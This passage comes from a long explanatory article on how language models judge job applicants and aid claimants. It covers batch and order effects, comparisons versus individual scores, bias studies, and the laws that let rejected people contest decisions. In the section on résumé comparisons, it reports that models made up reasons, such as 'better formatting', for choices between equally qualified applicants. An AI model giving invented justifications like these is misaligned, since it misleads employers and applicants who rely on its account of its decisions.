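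The overall score was misleading here as well. For a review about code comments, batching raised Llama's score from 0.37 to 0.46, even though it corrected only 29 decisions and introduced 85 new errors. The score rose because the 29 corrections were relevant papers that Llama had missed, and the measure penalizes missing a relevant paper more than including an irrelevant one. Applicants might not accept that trade-off, since a wrongly rejected applicant doesn't benefit when someone else is wrongly accepted.

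The direction of the changes depended on what share of the papers belonged in the review. In the four reviews where less than a fifth did, Llama accepted more papers in batches than alone, by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53 percent belonged, it accepted 25.3 points fewer in batches, and GPT-5-mini accepted 11.0 points fewer. Hida and colleagues suggest that a model may drift towards accepting a moderate share of any batch. In hiring, this would mean grading applicants on a curve that nobody had chosen, which would hurt good applicants judged in the same prompt as many other good ones.

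The evidence for this is thin because only one review was nearly balanced, each condition ran once, and the researchers used only one arrangement of batches. They therefore could not separate the effect of which papers shared a batch from the effect of their order. They also told the models what share of papers actually belonged, but this changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions when it judged papers in batches.

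### The missing test on résumés

Comments, short science answers, reviews and research abstracts differ from job applications. The science answers come closest, because grading one is a judgment about a student, but they are only about a sentence long and have a reference answer, while a résumé is much longer and has none. The extra length might help by giving the model more information. The lack of a reference answer might make the effects of batching worse, because batching mattered most where the right verdict was unclear.

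No published experiment seems to have directly measured how the verdict on a résumé changes with the other résumés in its batch. Roy and colleagues showed four applicants in every order but do not report changing who the four were. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) scored every résumé alone to keep comparisons from affecting the result. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* used random groups of three freelancers, which could in principle show a cohort effect if researchers compared how the same freelancer did in different groups.

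The closest evidence comes from a study described in Rozado (2026), in which models chose between a man and a woman with matched qualifications and picked the woman more often. The gap was not apparent when the models evaluated each résumé separately. The comparison might have created the preference. But the preference may also have been present in the separate evaluations, because one that adds only a tenth of a point to a candidate's score would be nearly invisible in the averages and could still decide many choices between equally qualified candidates.

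A direct test would take little work. A researcher could keep one résumé twelfth in a list of 25 and replace the other 24 many times, then repeat the test with the same 24 in different orders, and compare how much the verdict on the fixed résumé varied in each case.

### Learning from the pool or mere contrast

Seeing other options can sometimes change a judgment for a good reason. In an example that Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak, then switches to steak after learning that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner wants neither, but their presence on the menu suggests a good chef. The added options make the diner more likely to choose steak, which violates regularity.

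Other people's work can be informative about C's in the same way. If 24 classmates all misread question 7, the question was probably unclear, and C's misreading is weaker evidence that she doesn't know any biology. If A's project plan covers a power failure, an examiner may notice that C's plan doesn't. For side-by-side scoring, *You're Hired* prompted the model to reread the answers for differences such as a missed edge case or an unsupported claim. In each case the examiner learns something that was already true of the test or of C's work. With mere contrast, C's work seems worse beside A's even though the examiner has found nothing new in it.

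Adding Max gave the models very little new information. Max's 2 years of clinical experience are only weak evidence that Kim's 3 years are not so low for a nurse, because Max is just one candidate. Yet in one order of the candidates, adding Max raised GPT-4's probability of choosing Kim from almost zero to almost one.

The model could learn little from the other student answers either. Each answer came with its own question and reference answer, the random batches mixed different questions, and the prompt told the model to grade each answer on its own. The model also had all 25 texts before it wrote any verdict, so reordering them gave it no new information about anyone. Most of the changes in its decisions came from reordering the same 25 answers, so learning from the pool can't explain them.

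If models were mainly learning from the other items in a batch, their batched verdicts should also be right more often than their single verdicts where the two disagree. Xie and Alanwar compared each single verdict with the majority verdict from 15 batches. Where they differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time in only four of the ten combinations of model and task. In one of those four, it matched 83 percent of the time, so judging items together may sometimes help. But a change in strictness that happened to suit the labels could produce the same result.

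The direction of a change sometimes gives a clue to its cause. If a model inferred from a batch that relevant papers were common, it should accept more of them, but Llama accepted far fewer. With exams the direction doesn't help, because weak answers around C's could raise her grade either by suggesting that the exam was hard or by making her answer look better in comparison. An examiner could separate the two explanations by replacing the surrounding answers with equally weak ones to a different exam. Those aren't evidence of how hard C's exam was, so if her grade still rises, contrast is the more likely cause.

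A score of 68 alone doesn't show whether the model noticed a real gap in C's plan or merely compared it with A's. A written reason is more useful if it concerns C's own work, because anyone can check it without seeing A's plan. A reader can tell from C's plan whether it covers a power failure, but not whether it is "less impressive than the other candidates." But even a true criticism may not be what lowered the score. To find out more, the employer can instruct the model to consider power failures and have it score C's plan alone. If she gets 68 again, the lower score no longer depends on A's presence. The employer then has to apply the same instruction to everyone, including applicants whose batches contained no plan that mentioned a power failure.

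## Whether comparing candidates or scoring them alone gives better judgments

Judging every applicant alone is hard, though it seems worth doing because the other résumés in a prompt can lower C's score without revealing anything about her. An interviewer who gives C a mark out of 100 has to decide what a 74 means, and may decide differently next week. Saying that A is better than C needs no scale, so two interviewers can agree on it even if one would give the pair 82 and 74 and the other, who is stricter, 61 and 50. Ofqual relied on research into such judgments when it asked teachers to rank their students in 2020.

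Comparing two applicants also doesn't establish whether the better one can do the job, so which method gives better judgments depends partly on what the institution needs to know.

### Hiring someone to do sums

Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman tested the two methods on people in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012; published in a journal in 2016). Student volunteers first did two rounds of a task, either adding up sets of five two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. Men and women did about equally well on both tasks.

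Another 554 participants, all American college students, played employers. They learned each candidate's sex and first-round score, and that the average score was 10. They could hire a candidate or take someone from the pool at random, and they earned a dollar for every correct answer that person had given in the second round. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored either 9 or 10. Others saw a man and a woman together, one with a 9 and the other with a 10. On average, a random draw would do slightly better than a candidate with a 9.

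| Candidate for the sums | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen beside the other |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

The other 40 percent of employers who saw this pair chose the random draw. Across both tasks, about 51 percent of employers who judged one person at a time hired the below-average candidate, compared with 8 percent of those who judged two. Employers who saw one candidate also favoured the sex with the better reputation for the task (men for sums, women for words), hiring such candidates 66 percent of the time. When employers saw pairs, the favoured sex got 32 percent of the choices and the other got 31 percent.

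Part of this change comes from the number of options. Someone choosing at random would hire a given candidate half the time when the only alternative is the pool, and a third of the time when there is also a second candidate. But this can't explain why the woman did better in a pair than alone.

Bohnet and her co-authors suggest two explanations. A score of 9 may be hard to interpret in isolation, so the employer relies on a stereotype, whereas a second score provides a comparison. The second candidate may also be evidence about the stereotype, since a woman outscoring a man at arithmetic is a small reason to doubt that men are better at it. The first explanation is a little puzzling, because every employer already knew that the average was 10. Apparently a real rival who scored 10 influenced employers more than an average of 10 did.

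Employers seem to have preferred men for arithmetic because they mispredicted performance, not because they disliked women. In a separate test, the researchers gave employers the candidate's second-round score, so they had nothing to predict. In that test, 35 percent hired the man and 41 percent hired the woman.

This cohort effect improved the decision, so a judgment that depends on the other candidates isn't always worse. But the experiment gave comparison very favourable conditions. Each candidate had a single relevant score, and employers never saw a man and a woman with equal scores. Two real CVs rarely differ by one point on one scale. Even under these conditions, the complete reversal appeared only for sums. In the word task, employers paid attention to the scores whether they judged candidates together or alone.

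### Résumés with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues tested how well language models compare people. Like Roy and colleagues, they made pairs of résumés in which one was better by design. They used 186 job advertisements and created the difference by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications. They also made pairs of equally good résumés with different wording and added signs of race or sex. For these pairs, the right answer was to abstain.

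| Model | Right when résumés differ by one qualification | Right when they differ by three | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
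| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The table gives ranges because Castleman and colleagues used two of these nine models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to edit the résumés, and most judges did slightly worse on the ones Claude had edited. The last column covers only software engineering jobs. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes.

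The two Llama models show why the share of right answers can mislead. When the résumés differed by one qualification, the small model was right more often than the large one. But 94 percent of the large model's errors were abstentions, while in 65 percent of its errors the small model picked the weaker applicant. If those proportions held for the closest pairs, the large model picked the weaker applicant about 3 percent of the time and the small one about 22 percent. An employer that sends undecided cases to a recruiter should prefer the large model, even though it ranks last in the table.

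The small model also rarely abstained when the applicants were equal. Castleman and colleagues read some of the models' explanations for choosing between equals and found invented reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted similarly. The models generally abstained less when an award or a club membership revealed race or sex than when only a name did. With these explicit signs, they chose a White man over an equally qualified rival 14 percent of the time, compared with an average of 24 percent for the other groups.

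The share of right answers fell by an average of 9 percentage points on real, anonymized résumés that people had posted on Reddit.

Castleman and colleagues did not have the models score the same résumés, so none of this shows that models compare people better than they score them. Scores can also be sensitive to qualifications. Roy and colleagues found that they reflected a change better than pass-or-fail verdicts did.

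### How choices can run in a circle

Suppose a manager compares B, C and D on three skills and prefers whoever is ahead on more of them.

| Skill | Best | Middle | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | B | C | D |
| Writing | C | D | B |
| Planning | D | B | C |

B beats C on coding and planning. C beats D on coding and writing. D beats B on writing and planning. The manager has judged every comparison correctly, but the results form a circle, so nobody comes first. A mistake can also create a circle. If B really is better than C, and C better than D, wrongly choosing D over B will do it.

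Sorting people by score never produces a circle, because numbers always have an order, but that doesn't make the scores more reliable. If the manager gives three points for being best at a skill, two for the middle and one for the weakest, B, C and D tie at six points each, and the manager still can't choose among them. If the manager gave coding slightly more weight, B would win, but the final list wouldn't show how close the decision was.

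Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use circles to check how far a model's choices fit together. Their measure, the coefficient of consistency, comes from a 1940 paper by the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith. It requires a choice between every pair and counts the circular triads, which are groups of three in which each person beats one of the others and loses to the other:

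circular triads = number of groups of three − sum of w(w − 1) ÷ 2 over all the people

Here w is the number of people someone beats. The expression w(w − 1) ÷ 2 counts the pairs of people that this person beat. In any group of three without a circle, exactly one person beats both of the others, so the sum counts each of those groups once. Subtracting it leaves the circles. The coefficient is then:

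coefficient of consistency = 1 − circular triads ÷ largest possible number of circular triads

For n people, the largest possible number of circles is n(n² − 4) ÷ 24 if n is even and n(n² − 1) ÷ 24 if n is odd. A coefficient of 1 means there are no circles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

Now add A, who beats B, C and D, while those three still form a circle.

1. Four people make four groups of three.
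2. A has three wins, which contributes 3 × 2 ÷ 2 = 3. The others have one win each and contribute nothing.
3. The number of circular triads is 4 − 3 = 1.
4. The largest possible number is 4 × (16 − 4) ÷ 24 = 2.
5. The coefficient is 1 − 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.

If there is only one job, A gets it and the circle doesn't matter, even though a coefficient of 0.5 looks poor. With two jobs, the comparisons give no basis for choosing among B, C and D. A circle can also matter when the coefficient is high. Thirty applicants can have up to 1,120 circular triads, so a list with just one has a coefficient of 0.999. If the three people in that circle are competing for the last of ten places, the choice among them is still arbitrary. An employer should therefore check where the circles are in the ranking as well as how many there are.

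### Homeless households and emergency patients

Pokharel and colleagues applied this test to decisions about scarce help. They used records of people seeking homelessness services in St. Louis (325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people) and of 500 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Three small open models read two records at a time. The models had to pick the more vulnerable household, meaning the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years of receiving help, or the patient who should be seen first.

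Five hundred patients make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers had the models judge a random 40 percent of them and estimated the coefficient from the groups of three patients whose pairs were all in the sample. An algorithm turned the choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the process with a different random 40 percent and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The table gives the results for two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

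| People ranked | Consistency, Llama | Consistency, Qwen | Agreement between runs, Llama | Agreement between runs, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Families | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

For the emergency patients, Qwen's coefficient of 0.82 means that about 4.5 percent of groups of three were ranked in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce.

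The evidence for a trade-off between the two measures is weaker than Pokharel and colleagues suggest when they conclude that no model was best on both. Llama's choices contained the fewest circles and Qwen's rankings were the most stable, but Qwen's rankings were clearly more stable than Llama's only for families. For young people and emergency patients, the two models differed by less than 0.003, which is too little to establish a difference from one pair of runs.

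The distinction between the two measures is still useful because a model can be very consistent within a run and yet produce a different ranking the next time, when the software draws different pairs. An agreement of 0.93 means that 3.5 percent of pairs of families swapped order between runs. A family near the cut-off for housing could therefore gain or lose a place depending on which other families the software happened to compare it with. More comparisons would reduce this problem but would not remove circles.

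Neither measure shows whether a ranking is right. A program that always put the household with the alphabetically earlier surname first would produce no circles and, if it compared every pair, the same ranking every time. A model could also be perfectly consistent in favouring one racial group.

A council could check for circles before ranking everyone by estimating the coefficient from a random sample of 30 households, which takes 435 comparisons. Such a sample contains, on average, the same share of circular triads as the whole pool. Pokharel and colleagues also observed that this share stayed about the same as they included more people, and inferred that the models' circles do not come mainly from close calls. That inference doesn't follow, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the larger ones, which would keep the share steady on average whatever caused the circles.

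### Group bias in ratings and rankings

Comparing people side by side reduced bias among Bohnet's employers, but *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) found something closer to the reverse in language models. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Names signalled the claimant's race and sex, and every story appeared with every kind of name. The models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among several.

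In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, though the margin of error just included zero, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. The same models therefore favoured Asian claimants when rating them and penalized them when ranking them.

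These effects are small. A difference of 0.067 places amounts to losing one place in every 15 rankings. The reason for the request mattered far more. People whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received an average of $469 more than people whose trouble came from their own choice.

How the models divided the money also depended on how obvious the test was. The typical model split it equally every time when the requests differed only in the race suggested by the name, but only 2 percent of the time when they also told different stories. The average gap between White and other claimants rose from $36 to $121 with the different stories. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the obvious version as a test of bias, but notes that an equal split is the right answer when the requests are otherwise identical. Some of the increase in the gap may be chance, because Lukk averaged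 the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, and varied stories make such gaps noisier.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they presented 12 profiles under 40 names each. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in groups of four.

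They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', about half the difference in Lukk's study. In the rankings, the two groups differed by 0.008 places.

This null result has limits, some of which Vohra and Ravikiran point out. They allowed tied ranks, whereas Lukk asked for a strict order, so they could not have detected a penalty that arises only when a model must rank people it would otherwise tie. They also used only 12 profiles and indicated race and sex only through names. Their ranking result is precise only for hiring, where they collected extra data and could rule out a difference of more than about 0.05 places. In lending and triage, they could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one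 Lukk found.

Another problem is that the precise hiring result compares Black and White applicants, while Lukk found a clear ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. It therefore rules out an effect that Lukk had not reported. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models Lukk's original requests, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower, almost exactly his figure, but the margin of error included zero. The reversal could be specific to requests for aid, or too small for this study to detect elsewhere. Either way, there is little reason to expect a large reversal in hiring.

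Scoring people alone does not remove group bias either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, 18 models judged résumés for jobs in Singapore. The languages, hobbies and volunteering on each résumé suggested an ethnic group and a sex. The models compared each résumé with a version that left these details out, and also scored every résumé separately. In the comparisons, the best-treated group won 6.5 percentage points more often, on average, than the worst-treated group. In the scoring, the best-treated group's résumés got the top score for a job 6.3 points more often than the worst-treated group's. The two figures measure different things, but résumés with Chinese or Caucasian associations generally did best under both methods.

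The effect of sex depended on the method. When the models scored résumés separately, the men's versions did better in all four ethnic groups. When the models compared résumés, the women's versions did better among Indian and Malay candidates.

### When a model may call it a tie

Some differences between groups appear only because the model has to pick a winner. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added short passages about activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. They kept everything else the same, including the languages listed. Nine open models then compared pairs of résumés in both orders.

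When the prompt forbade ties, comparisons against Anglo applicants gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, below the American warning level of 0.80. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 percent of pairs, and the gap disappeared. When the models scored résumés one at a time, scores for the minority and Anglo versions differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

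Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, and it is spurious as a measure of how the models assess the applicants. Most of the models treated the résumés as equal when ties were allowed, and when they had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked the one listed first. But an employer that forbids ties will reject people on the basis of those forced choices, even if the model would otherwise have called a tie. The finding is a reason to allow ties, but it shouldn't reassure employers that still forbid them.

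Allowing ties isn't a complete remedy. The comparisons in *Small Changes, Big Impact* also allowed them, and a gap between groups remained. Those résumés listed different languages, whereas Chen and Xiao had kept languages the same, which may explain part of the difference between the studies' results. A model can also declare too many ties. Llama 3.3 70B abstained in roughly half of the pairs that differed by one qualification, although every pair had a better applicant. When only one person can have the job, the employer still has to choose between tied applicants.

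### Which format to trust for which decision

An institution that will pass everyone who meets a standard should score each person individually. Comparing candidates can't show whether any of them meets the standard, because someone comes out ahead even in a pool where nobody is competent. Accuracy at comparing pairs doesn't show that a model can apply the standard either, since a model that always identifies which of two nurses has more of the required qualifications may still set the pass mark in the wrong place.

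When there are more qualified people than places, the institution has to decide who is better, and asking for a direct comparison has advantages. Scores often bunch together, and the employers in Bohnet's study made fewer bad choices when they could see both candidates. But employers most need comparisons between people who are nearly equal, and models do worst on those. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never went wrong when two résumés differed by three qualifications, but it failed to pick the better one in about a tenth of pairs that differed by only one. In a close case, a comparison deserves trust only if the model gives the same answer with the files in the opposite order and was free to call a tie.

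A panel of people can expect the benefit that Bohnet and her co-authors found if it has comparable evidence about each candidate's work, such as results on the same task. A panel with only two dissimilar CVs has to decide how much each difference matters, and the experiment does not rule out stereotypes influencing that decision.

An employer testing for group bias should use the same format and the same rule about ties that it uses in hiring. Equal average ratings do not guarantee equal treatment in a ranking, and a forced choice can show a large gap where separate scores show almost none. The test should also include applicants who differ in more than their names, since models tend to treat applications equally when they are identical except for the name.

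Some decisions need both kinds of judgment. A patient in cardiac arrest needs immediate treatment whoever else is waiting, but when two patients have less urgent problems, one may have to wait for the other. Pokharel and colleagues asked the models to give each emergency patient a severity level and to choose who should go first. If a model gives one patient the more urgent level but puts the other first, a nurse should look at both patients before relying on either answer.

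## How a rejected person can contest a comparative decision

If a hospital tells a nurse it rejected her because she has no licence, she can check her own papers and send a copy of the licence if she has one. If it tells her that other applicants ranked higher, she cannot check this herself, because she would need to know how the others scored and their applications are confidential.

The vaguer reason can also hide a simple mistake. If a model overlooked her licence and so ranked her fortieth, the hospital could truthfully tell her that 39 people ranked higher, and she would never learn about an error she could have corrected in a minute.

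### What a useful explanation would contain

Suppose C scored 74 in the pool where the others scored 82, 78, 71 and 60. The information she needs to contest her rejection depends on how the employer used the score.

| Reason for the rejection | What C needs to know | What she can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks a requirement | the requirement, and what the employer recorded about her | all of it |
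| Her score is below a fixed pass mark | the pass mark, her score and the reasons for it | whether the reasons fit her file |
| There are too few places | her score and reasons, the number of places, the lowest successful score | her own score, but not the others' |
| Her position in the group is too low | her mark, the formula, the group's average and spread | the arithmetic, but not the average |
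| The order or the batch lowered her score | her results in other orders and batches | nothing |

With two places, the cut-off is B's score of 78, the lowest successful score. Telling C the cut-off reveals almost nothing about anyone in a pool of 400 strangers, but if five colleagues are competing for promotion, she may be able to work out whose score it is.

The last row requires an experiment. Suppose C scored 68 in a batch of 25 and the pass mark is 70. The employer can rerun the identical prompt, then put the same 25 files in a different order, then score her file alongside different ones. If she fails every time in the original arrangement but passes in 30 of 100 others, the arrangement is probably why she missed the interview. Where places are limited, the employer has to rerun the whole pool, because B's score may change too. The employer can do this only if it kept the original files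 and prompt.

A few reruns prove little. An applicant who would pass in 14 percent of arrangements still has about a 5 percent chance of failing 20 reruns in a row. With 100 reruns, an applicant who has that same 5 percent chance of failing every time would pass in only about 3 percent of arrangements.

Asking the model why it rejected C is easier but much less reliable. Castleman and colleagues found that models made up differences between equally good résumés. A better test is to change one thing in C's file, such as adding the certificate she supposedly lacked, and see whether the decision changes.

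### When one company scores and another decides

European data protection law gives people some of the information they need to contest a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organization may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their own data and, for these automated decisions, to get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

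An employer could try to avoid these duties by buying scores from a vendor and having an employee sign the rejections. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) dealt with a similar arrangement in *SCHUFA*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

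The German court hearing her case saw that this could leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU resolved this problem by treating the score itself as the decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

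The reasoning should extend to hiring, since the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. But a ranking affects people differently depending on their position. If a recruiter opens only the top 20 files out of 400, the software has in effect rejected the person ranked 300th. The person ranked 15th, whose file the recruiter read and put aside, has a weaker case under Article 22.

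### Explaining the logic without exposing other people

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency sent her information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

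A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. So that she could verify this information, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If that comparison had shown that people with the same characteristics received different scores, CK would have had good reason to doubt the explanation.

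The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

For C, such an account might be that one more year of experience would have raised her score to 79 and got her a place. That is useful but incomplete, because she would also have got a place if B had not applied. If the employer scored her in a batch, the procedure "actually applied" included reading her file alongside 24 others. An honest explanation should include that, though no court seems to have ruled on it yet. The model's own account of its reasons wouldn't satisfy the test if those reasons had no effect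 on the score.

If an organization thinks that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or third parties' data, such as other people's scores, the CJEU requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because national law cannot fix the outcome of that weighing in advance.

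Rejected applicants in Europe can't simply demand the winner's file. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, appeared to meet the advertised requirements for a software job at a German company, but she applied twice without getting an interview. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU equality law did not entitle her even to know whether the company had hired someone else. But it added that a court could count a refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination, which gives employers a reason to disclose something.

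### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter genuinely consider each file. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people help make. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that filter job applications, grade students or assess creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

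C could therefore ask an employer whether the model had ranked her against other applicants or scored her alone, and how the recruiter had used the result. The article doesn't expressly entitle her to see the other applicants' scores or to have the model run again. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 86 starts to apply, but applicants may not be able to rely on it by then. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for hiring software. The proposal would keep Article 86's date but delay the section that defines which systems are high-risk. An employer could then argue that Article 86 doesn't apply yet because no system counts as high-risk until that section takes effect. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers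 to a list in an annex, which includes hiring software. The applicant's argument seems weaker, because the article requires the system to be high-risk as well as listed.

### Comparators in American courts

American employers have no general duty to explain a rejection, though specific laws require notice when the rejection is based on certain grounds, such as a criminal record. An applicant who suspects discrimination usually has to sue and then demand evidence about her comparators, the similar people whom the employer treated better.

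The plaintiffs in *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), Anthony Ash and John Hithon, were Black superintendents at an Alabama poultry plant who had sought promotion to shift manager. Tyson promoted two white men instead. In such cases the employer gives a lawful reason for its choice, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext, for example by proving that he was better qualified than the person chosen. The Eleventh Circuit had said that this works only if the difference in qualifications would virtually "jump off the page and slap you in the face".

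The Supreme Court called that image unhelpful and imprecise. It confirmed that superior qualifications can sometimes be enough to show pretext but declined to say how superior they must be. It mentioned standards from other cases, including "clearly superior" qualifications and a gap so large that no reasonable person could have made the employer's choice. Slightly better qualifications are therefore unlikely to be enough by themselves, and an employer may choose freely between equally qualified candidates as long as its reason is lawful.

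A model's scores could help either side. If an employer passed over a Black applicant who scored 82 for a white applicant who scored 74, the scores would be evidence against the employer. If the employer followed the ranking, it already has a neutral reason for its decision, and the plaintiff has to show that the model misjudged the candidates or that the employer's reliance on it was a pretext. Evidence that swapping the order of the two files reverses the result would weaken the employer's claim that it chose the better candidate. But it wouldn't prove discrimination, since position in a list is not a protected trait.

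### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected his claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, though Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had not brought a case of its own over AI in the workplace.

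The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and rejection rates. The judge answered that they had one important thing in common, because Workday's recommendations had allegedly made them all compete "on unequal footing".

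An applicant seeking an order to stop the practice, then, need not show that she was qualified or would have got the job. This suits comparative decisions. Suppose an unlawful bias takes six points from C and leaves her with 68. If there are two places and A and B both score more than 74, C would miss out even with her points restored, but she has still had to compete at a disadvantage. A claim for damages is harder because her qualifications might matter.

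Applicants may not know whether they belong in the case, because they would first have to learn how one of Workday's tools labelled them. The tool labels an applicant's match with a job "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and reports the label to the employer. The court left the parties to discuss whether a label below "strong" counts as a denied recommendation.

The plaintiffs have also struggled to get comparison data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). Workday could release a customer's data under a court order, but the judge held that this did not give it legal control of the data. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the customers own the data under the contract. The plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some of those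 customers, who told them to ask Workday. The German court noticed a similar gap in *SCHUFA*. The American judge could only encourage the parties to work together.

The judge also let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests, because the company's lawyers had curated the data to give legal advice. The judge did not think Workday had waived the privilege by publicly mentioning that it does such testing. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to structure their tests under lawyers' direction. That may be sensible for a company, but a rejected applicant can then read that the software was tested without learning the results.

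In June the court let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. It also let one plaintiff argue that the software infers illness from signs such as medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The court dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because she had added it without permission.

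In the latest reported ruling, on 6 July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the decision). The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held that they can't, so the age claim could still fail on a later appeal. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

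### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

Two applicants are suing Eightfold, the hiring software company whose model Anzenberg and colleagues tested, on grounds that do not require proof of discrimination. Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, filed in January 2026, argues that Eightfold's assessments are "consumer reports" under the 1970 Act, which is best known for regulating credit agencies. Before an employer rejects someone because of such a report, it must give her a copy and a chance to dispute errors.

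One plaintiff, Erin Kistler, has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. The complaint alleges that Eightfold combined her application with data from elsewhere, including social media, and ranked her against other applicants without letting her see the result. Eightfold has denied scraping social media.

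Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case as being in federal court in California. As of early December, no court seems to have ruled on whether the assessments are consumer reports. The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supports their reading, but the bureau withdrew it in May 2025, so they will have to rely mainly on the statute.

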